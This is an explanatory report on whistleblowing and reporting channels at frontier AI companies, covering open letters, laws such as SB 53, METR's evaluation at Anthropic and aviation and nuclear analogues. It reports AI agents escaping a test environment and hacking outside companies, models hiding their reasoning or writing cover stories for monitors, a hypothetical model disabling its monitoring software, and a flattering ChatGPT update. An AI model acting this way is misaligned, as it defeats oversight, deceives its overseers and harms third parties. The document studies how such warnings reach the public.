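| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent body | OpenAI published a policy that bans retaliation and recognizes a right to report to government agencies | Published in October 2024, though OpenAI said it "has long had" the policy |
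| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other processes fail | None of the changes AIWI lists covers this | |

The companies did not fully meet any of the requests, and the biggest concession came before the letter, after the scandal over the exit agreements. That scandal had also brought the signatories their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. The letter did more to keep people discussing the subject than to win concessions. Nanda kept his job and still leads a team at DeepMind, and another signatory, William Saunders, testified to the Senate that September. AIWI also traces several later bills to the case.

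OpenAI whistleblowers also used an official channel in June 2024, when they filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC regulates American financial markets and forbids contracts that discourage people from reporting to it. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes a follow-up letter written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, so it is unclear whether they also signed the open letter. Their evidence was much stronger than the open letter's because they could give the agency the contracts.

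Their lawyer said the SEC had responded, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, but the newspaper couldn't establish whether the agency was investigating. AIWI knows of no public action since. Five senators wrote to Altman in July, and on 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote that the agreements might be "stifling your employees" (Grassley, 2024).

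### A letter the chief executive signed

Two years later, AI company employees signed another open letter, and this time many of their bosses signed too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the weeks before the letter. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide and disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

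"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, on 28 July. It said that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that work, but took no position on when to use them.

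A copy of the list from that day, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved, has 1,134 signatories. The count was 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask that uses signatures from the evening of 28 July and staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
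|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google row is doubtful because the signatories include people at Google Cloud, while the staff number is far too small to cover all of Google. The other two rows don't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed, and people sign more readily when their boss already has.

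OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed the petition. Afterwards, Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said the world might at some point need to slow AI progress and that it hoped to help the government develop the means to do so.

Amodei also signed "Pacing the Frontier," so an Anthropic employee who signed it wasn't going around him the way William Sims went around his superiors by writing to Theodore Roosevelt. The statement described a problem that no company could solve alone. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and a chief executive can't escape it any more than a junior engineer can. Only someone with authority over all the companies, such as a government, can change it, though foreign companies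 would still be outside that government's control.

The chief executive's signature makes the letter harder to dismiss as the work of a few malcontents, but it also makes each employee's signature weaker evidence of what that employee believes. Kokotajlo's refusal put millions of dollars at risk, so it was good evidence that he meant it, whereas signing something your company supports carries little risk and may even please your manager. Still, 267 of the launch-day signatories, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but the number suggests that official approval didn't make everyone comfortable being named.

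Executives are unlikely to sign a text that accuses them of anything. "Pacing the Frontier" disclosed no test results and named no company's failures. Its new information was the number and seniority of insiders willing to say publicly that AI development might move too fast.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. The letter opened by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this wasn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts are arguing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if they disagreed like that about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. He thought "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or human extinction, so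 readers could assume the milder meaning when signatories meant extinction. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would restrain machines much smarter than people. But he praised the sentence about progress outrunning control and the admission that society might need to buy time.

Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it because a blunter text would have lost signatures, which is probably true. As a result, the number of signatures doesn't show how many people hold the stronger view. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down," while a colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and wanted only the option of a slower pace. The Decoder also found that the signatories' comments contradicted each other.

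Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the letter on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), though he also cited the hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated those incidents. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) presents the pause as partly a response to employees' concerns, but the incidents alone are enough to explain it. By the day after the letter appeared, Mowshowitz had already cited a podcast in which Altman said that OpenAI had partly halted work to deal with them. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

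### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was among the launch-day signatories. He resigned early in September and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." He said that people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they didn't trust any competitor to be as careful.

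His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, an Associated Press story (Huamani, 2026). In the posts quoted there and by Nolan, he described attitudes and made predictions, but gave no document, test or incident that the public didn't already know about. He has worked at both companies, so he is a useful witness to how people there think, but he is only one witness, and his main charge, that they are irresponsible, is a judgment.

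Two of his colleagues supplied better evidence while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right about the staff's beliefs. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

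Hubinger's 10% estimate is not a very unusual opinion. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is a factual claim, which the company could have refuted by publishing one. As head of alignment science, he is in a good position to know whether a plan exists, and admitting that it doesn't embarrasses his employer.

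Both men still had their jobs when Nolan reported their posts on 9 September, but only days had passed, too few to show that speaking out was safe. Their seniority may also have protected them. A new hire who wrote the same thing would have had less reason to expect tolerance.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic had already said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension," so Coxon's post did not prompt that promise. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he had already been calling for regulation. The post's clearest effect was the size of the audience it reached. Skeptics suspected it was a marketing stunt, since AI companies have often advertised how powerful their products are by warning about them, and both companies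 were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied this, and the motive seems unlikely because he had resigned from one of the companies and urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November Axios published allegations that were more serious than any of the earlier ones and harder for an outsider to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

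The sources said that in internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Developers have often monitored a model by having it write out its reasoning before it acts, so that a person or another program can spot a plan to break the rules. According to the sources, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them. If the sources are right, written reasoning that shows no such plan is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

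Those claims would be new evidence if someone could examine the tests. Mills gives no test results, failure rates or documents, so a reader can't tell whether a model deceived its monitors once in ten trials or once in a million. The fear that executives would choose profit over safety and the complaint that they had lost touch with the risks are opinions.

The number of sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Two dozen people who separately saw models evade control would make the claim very probably true, but their accounts add little to one another if most of them heard about the same few tests from colleagues. "Many employees" is also vague. On Trask's figures, the two companies have about 16,000 staff, so two dozen sources would be around one in 650 even if all of them worked there. Some people in the debate were outsiders. The July letter is better evidence of how many employees are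 worried, though only about its milder claim.

There are still reasons to take the report seriously. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and attacked other companies, so loss of control in tests was no longer hypothetical. People describing confidential work can also be expected to stay anonymous, and the 2024 letter had asked for a safe way to describe such work.

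An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

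In its answer, Anthropic makes a good point against keeping the strongest models inside the company, one of the remedies employees were debating. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. But in the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company confirms or denies that models had hidden their reasoning or escaped control. Both companies described steps they had already taken, so the article didn't cause those steps, although the arguments inside the companies may have.

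## Reporting routes open to AI company employees

In December 2026, an engineer at a frontier AI developer who finds something dangerous has more places to report it than the signatories of the 2024 open letter had. Her employer may well have a hotline, California protects some reports to its attorney general, and outside evaluators occasionally work inside the companies. But each route covers only some kinds of evidence, and few cover warnings about dangers that are legal.

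### OpenAI's hotline

In January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company rule, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers, third parties or society, so an engineer doesn't have to identify a broken law before raising one. OpenAI's examples include gaps in its launch process and weak protection against known misuse.

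Someone who reports misconduct at OpenAI should hear back within two business days. The company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, and for some complaints it may check for retaliation about a month after closing the case.

OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns is looser. The company prefers that staff raise them in ordinary discussions about research and launches. If that fails or feels unsafe, an engineer can go to Compliance, the department that oversees reported concerns, or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance also runs. The line takes anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them. Compliance then consults experts on the subject and decides whether the right people are already handling the decision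 or the matter should go to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. It aims to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. Such a check could have helped before the *Challenger* launch, when Arnold Aldrich never heard about the O-rings. It would have helped Thiokol's engineers much less, because their managers had heard the whole argument and overruled them.

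Few people understand a new model well, and some of them will have built it, so the experts assessing a safety concern could easily end up judging their own work, as Marta's battery group did with its pump. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases, but it mentions no such check for safety concerns and sets no deadline for handling them.

OpenAI's policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including the press, as misconduct. Staff may go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first, but the policy has no general exception for disclosures to journalists or to safety researchers at other organizations.

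AIWI's main objection is that the ban on retaliation may not be legally binding. It explains that American employees usually can't enforce internal policies in court, because standard contracts let management dismiss them at will. AIWI also objects that OpenAI hasn't ruled out using attorney-client privilege to keep its investigations out of a lawsuit. If it did, an engineer who sued over her dismissal might be unable to get the record of what the company did with her warning.

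AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that employees had reported internally in more than 90% of the retaliation cases they brought against companies under federal law. One would expect roughly that share if nine in ten people report internally first and every route is equally risky, so the figure alone is not a reason to avoid the hotline. All six named whistleblowers in AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reported internally first. Comparing the risks would also require counting the people who used each route and suffered no retaliation.

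Anonymity has limits too, because a report's contents can point to its author. One of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, concerns a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to compare leaked news stories with internal messages and documents and identify employees who had access to the leaked facts. The team was looking for people who talk to journalists, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata of Integrity Line reports. But if only three people ran a test, a report about that test narrows the likely sources to those three, however secure the reporting software is.

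### What the other companies publish

Anthropic publishes a summary of its whistleblowing policy. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic names three main channels for safety reports and protects the confidentiality of people who use them. Anthropic gave the institute more detail in a survey, and AIWI says the company has committed to publishing the full policy.

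The institute also scores companies on whether their non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements allow safety whistleblowing. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition, Anthropic got 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements can't prevent whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got 7, while Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI, got 0. A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection. Its employees have less to rely on, but the score doesn't show that the company silences anyone.

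In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI appears to have answered that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a poor reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI. The institute's later *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists Google's general code of conduct. Of the three answers it records about who is responsible for whistleblowing reports, two included the board or its audit committee, and one gave only the compliance or legal department.

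None of this shows how Google, Meta or SpaceXAI handle a safety report after receiving it. AIWI argues that nobody can judge whether staff or the public can depend on the policies without seeing them. It also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their own company's rules.

Google's parent company and Meta have one anonymous route to the board because a federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires the audit committee of every listed company to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. For many years, an engineer at Meta who thought a model was dangerous had no equivalent legal right.

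### California's SB 53

California created a reporting route with SB 53, which followed the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements and has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The whistleblower section protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior, but it may not include a programmer who finds the same evidence while repairing a database. This limit is strange because people outside such roles found the faults in earlier cases. Submarine captains found the torpedo faults, but assessing torpedoes was Newport's job, so a law written this way would probably not have protected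 the captains.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

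The words "single incident" exclude harms that accumulate across separate incidents. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 reached hundreds of millions of people, but a tester who warned about it wouldn't have met this standard even if it had hurt thousands of them one at a time. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer the older federal test of a "substantial and specific" danger, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe.

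A covered employee may take such evidence to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act doesn't protect disclosures to the press. If the company punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. That rule would matter in a dispute like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, where the company and the employee give different reasons for a dismissal.

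Large developers must also run an internal process that accepts anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month and, at least once a quarter, share each report and the company's response with officers and directors, except anyone accused in that report. Compliance therefore can't withhold reports about catastrophic risks from the board, though the directors don't have to act on them. OpenAI's published policy doesn't mention monthly updates or quarterly sharing, but the company may handle these in a separate procedure.

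Nobody outside the government knows how often employees have reported to the attorney general. The act does not require annual public summaries until 2027.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it has no whistleblower section. The state's ordinary labor law is more useful to an engineer. It protects any employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, so a dangerous practice is covered even if it is legal. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before going to a public body, except in an emergency or when she fears that someone will destroy the evidence.

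States mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Since 2025, Illinois has had a similar rule for employees who report dangers to public bodies. Its new AI law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could reveal a failed test without any employee having to report it, if the auditors know to ask for it.

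In the European Union, the whistleblower directive of 2019 requires employers with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. According to OpenAI's appendix for Europe, the protection covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help the whistleblower. It can also cover someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report brought no timely action or the person reasonably believes that the danger is imminent. None of the state laws above protects people who go to the press. The European system's weakness for safety warnings is that a report generally has to concern a possible breach of EU law.

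Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley's bill was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the strongest proposal available. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, either inside the company or to the government. It would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. The amendment would extend these protections to contractors. AIWI lists double back pay and legal fees among the remedies in Grassley's bill.

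### A failed test that breaks no law

Suppose Priya is an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco. She runs 200 trials in which a model is supposed to leave its monitoring software alone, and in 12 it switches the software off. The company plans to release the model in three weeks. No law forbids owning a model that fails this test.

| Where Priya takes the result | Her protection |
|---|---|
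| Her manager or the company hotline | The company's own promise, if its policy resembles OpenAI's; SB 53 as well, if she and the danger qualify |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | SB 53, if she and the danger qualify |
| An outside evaluator | None of these laws, and the company may treat it as a leak unless it approved the contact |
| A journalist | None of these laws |

If Priya's job is to test models for this kind of behavior, she is probably a covered employee. If she works on the monitoring software and noticed the failures in its logs, a court might say she isn't.

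The danger is harder to establish. SB 53's list includes a model evading its developer's control, so the failure is of the right type. But Priya also needs reasonable cause to believe that it could contribute to a disaster on the scale the act requires. Her result suggests that the model does this in between 3% and 10% of such trials. It gives almost no evidence of what the model would do next, as a lawyer for the company would point out. Her belief can be reasonable under the act even if it turns out to be wrong, but reasonable people disagree a lot about whether a failure like this could lead to such a disaster.

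Priya's best argument may come from her employer's own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with. If the company has promised not to release a model that disables its monitors, releasing this one would break the law, and Priya's trials would be evidence of a violation. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or to a superior, so her job description would no longer matter much. However, this works only if the framework contains a definite promise. Staff have little to report if their company commits to very little, which gives companies a bad incentive to avoid commitments.

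If Priya did the same job in New York, she could skip most of this and argue that the danger was substantial and specific. The federal bill would give her much the same argument nationwide. AIWI advises getting a lawyer before raising a concern, even internally. That seems excessive in most cases but sensible in hers, since so much depends on two definitions.

### METR inside Anthropic

Evidence can also leave a company with its permission. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews with employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount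 and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmarks alone can't support the conclusion, so it depends heavily on the unpublished evidence.

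METR had also read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the actual speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

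Since 1.97 is less than two, the public sentence was accurate about that indicator. But a reader would hardly have guessed that the figure was only 0.03 below two, or that the company thought two was within reach. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Marta's supervisor made a similar change to her report, replacing the count of three failures in forty with the statement that the pump "starts intermittently in the cold".

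The understatement was important because METR's evaluators thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although they agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The public learned this without any employee having to leak the private report, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators access.

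For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The assessment reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR listed them by type in a table so that readers would know what kinds of information were missing. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

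Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is that the details could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, and publishing them would be harmful if rapid progress is dangerous. But the details are also commercially valuable, as Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, acknowledged in a letter to a House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The risk of helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold the report from a parliamentary committee than from the public, because a committee doesn't train AI models, though committees do sometimes leak. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz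 (2026) supports Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under a weaker agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The autumn evaluators saw much more, so there was much more for Anthropic to remove.

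METR admits that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it depends on them for access much as Colonel Burton depended on the Army for Bradleys. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

Evaluators are an unreliable route for an individual engineer. METR went to Anthropic with its own question, and someone with evidence about a different danger had no particular reason to expect an interview. Talking to evaluators can also be risky. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch et al. (2026) note in their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact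 for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. All three deny going beyond their jobs.

Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. The three may have broken a rule, but staff who deal with evaluators will have noticed that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside evaluator.

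### Pilots report to NASA

American aviation has a reporting system run by an agency with no power over the people who use it. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to TWA's pilots.

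The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and kept paying for the program. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong, with a name and contact details on a detachable strip.
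2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and removes identifying details from the account.
4. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the other reports go into a public database.
5. If the FAA later pursues the reporter for the same event, the receipt can spare him or her a fine or a suspension.

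The last step applies only if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the reporter was unfit to fly. The reporter must also have filed within ten days of the event, or of learning about it, and have no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Its regulations forbid it to use the reports themselves as evidence, except those about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities.

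People in aviation have sent more than two million reports to NASA's reporting program, recently around 100,000 a year, and NASA has issued thousands of alerts. The program's effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but better engines, cockpit warning systems and training all helped. NASA also warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them, and the promise of leniency affects that choice.

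OpenAI's Integrity Line is anonymous but not independent, since Compliance works for the company whose product is in question. It also gives employees no incentive to report their own mistakes. An engineer who switched off a monitor to finish a training run on time, and then saw the model misbehave, has good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI promises not to punish her for reporting, but it doesn't promise leniency for switching off the monitor.

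Copying the system would be difficult, though. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so leaving the name off a report is enough to make it anonymous. Only a few people may have seen a new model's worst test, so colleagues could guess who reported it. Airlines also lose little when a competitor learns about a confusing approach chart, but Anthropic thinks competitors could use much of what METR saw.

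### A panel for nuclear engineers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a differing professional opinion process for its own staff who think the agency has made a wrong technical decision. Because the process is internal, it resembles NASA's formal dissent process more than a hotline for power plant workers.

The employee first tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written statement of the decision, the objection and what could happen if the agency does nothing. A program manager checks that the statement fits the process and sends it to a senior manager, usually the head of the office concerned. That manager appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one chosen from names the employee has proposed. The panel interviews the employee, agrees with them on exactly what is in dispute, and writes a report. The senior manager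 must then decide in writing. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to the agency's top staff official, and can ask for the file to be made public.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its formal dissent process only a handful of times a year. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the reactors harder than the plant's license allowed for. A review panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. But Peck got a technical answer, and outsiders can now read both sides' arguments.

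Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success but waited much longer for it. In the early 1990s he objected to rules that let plants keep using steam generator tubes with certain cracks. Those thin tubes help keep radioactive water inside the reactor system. In 2001 the agency's independent advisory committee agreed with some of his points and recommended more research.

Unlike the NRC's process, OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns lacks a reviewer whom the engineer has helped to choose, a written decision on the technical merits, and an appeal. Adding these would not require publishing a trade secret. In the NRC's process, however, the manager who picks the panel and makes the decision may run the office that the employee is criticizing. The process also offers no useful anonymity, because the panel has to question the employee who objected.

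Speed would be the biggest problem for an AI company. Even a fast panel takes months, and Priya's model ships in three weeks. A panel could help her only if the release had to wait for its answer, as the 1987 live-fire law made full production of a new armored vehicle wait for the test.

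## Which channels carried the evidence, and why

Twelve of the cases so far have enough detail to compare. The times are approximate and run from the first serious warning, or another starting point if the table gives one, to a change that dealt with the warning.

| Case | Person's position | Form of the evidence | Who controlled the test | Channel | Sponsor | Time to correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
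| Sims, gunnery | Lieutenant | Hit counts | Bureau of Ordnance, later Sims as inspector | Official reports, then a letter to the president | Roosevelt and Taylor | 2 years | Navy adopted the method |
| Fiske, telescope sight | Lieutenant | Test shots | Fiske, with the bureau's backing | Official letter to the bureau | Folger | Months for a second trial, a decade for general use | Navy adopted the sight late |
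| Mitchell, bombers | Brigadier general | Sunken ships | Navy set the rules, Mitchell's fliers attacked | Congress and the press | No lasting one | 26 years, to an independent air force | Court-martial |
| Moffett, carriers | Rear admiral, bureau chief | Landing times, exercise results | The fleet's own fliers | Chain of command and Congress | Needed none, sponsored others | 5 years, to the 1926 law | Navy had trained carrier officers when war came |
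| Mark 14 torpedo | Submarine captains | Failed shots, then holes in a net | Newport, then Lockwood | Reports to their own admiral | Lockwood, then Nimitz | 8 to 25 months from Pearl Harbor | Navy fixed all three faults |
| Burton, Bradley | Colonel | Shots at loaded vehicles | Army | Defense Department, then Congress | Members of Congress | 2 years | Test law, modified vehicle |
| *Challenger* | Contractor's engineers | Soot past a seal, stiff rubber | Thiokol and NASA | Memo, then a teleconference | None | None before the accident | Seven deaths |
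| Rocha, *Columbia* | NASA engineer | Film of the foam strike | Shuttle managers | E-mail to his own superiors | None | None before the accident | Seven deaths |
| Aschenbrenner, security | Researcher | Memo | OpenAI | Board members | The board, briefly | Unknown | Dismissal, for disputed reasons |
| ChatGPT flattery | Expert testers | Impressions | OpenAI | Release review | None known | Days after release | OpenAI withdrew the update |
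| Tumbler Ridge account | Safety reviewers | A user's messages | OpenAI | Internal review | None known | Within 8 months, for new criteria | No referral, eight people killed |
| Kokotajlo, exit contract | Departing researcher | The contract | No test needed | Web forum and press | None | A week after the Vox article | OpenAI dropped the clause |

The strength of the evidence explains less than one would hope about which channels carried it. OpenAI's reviewers had a user's own messages, but the company didn't call the police. Sims had hit counts but got no answer. Lockwood had only three torpedoes and a fishing net, but he controlled the test, and the bureau admitted the depth error within two months. Kokotajlo's evidence was a contract, which needed no test.

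It also mattered where the ordinary chain of command led. The submarine captains complained to their own admiral, who didn't work for the Bureau of Ordnance. Sims sent his reports by the proper route, which ended at the office whose sights he was criticizing. The Thiokol engineers' route ended with managers who were on the phone with their biggest customer. In this small sample, the chain of command carried evidence fairly well unless it led to the responsible office, in which case people needed a bypass. Rocha's case doesn't quite fit, because his superiors in engineering weren't the people who had accepted the foam, but they didn't run the flight either.

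### Posen's civilians

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about who gets a military to change. They study innovation rather than warnings, but the subjects overlap because someone who says a method doesn't work often has another to offer.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. As Hayes and Smith summarize his argument, large organizations run on routines. A new doctrine (the accepted way of fighting) makes everything less predictable while people learn it, so officers avoid it. Militaries change mainly after a defeat or when civilians intervene. Civilians don't know enough to write doctrine themselves, so they rely on mavericks inside the service for the details. Posen found little innovation that the services had started themselves. The two clear examples of innovation, Britain's air defense system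 and Germany's blitzkrieg, both had civilian help.

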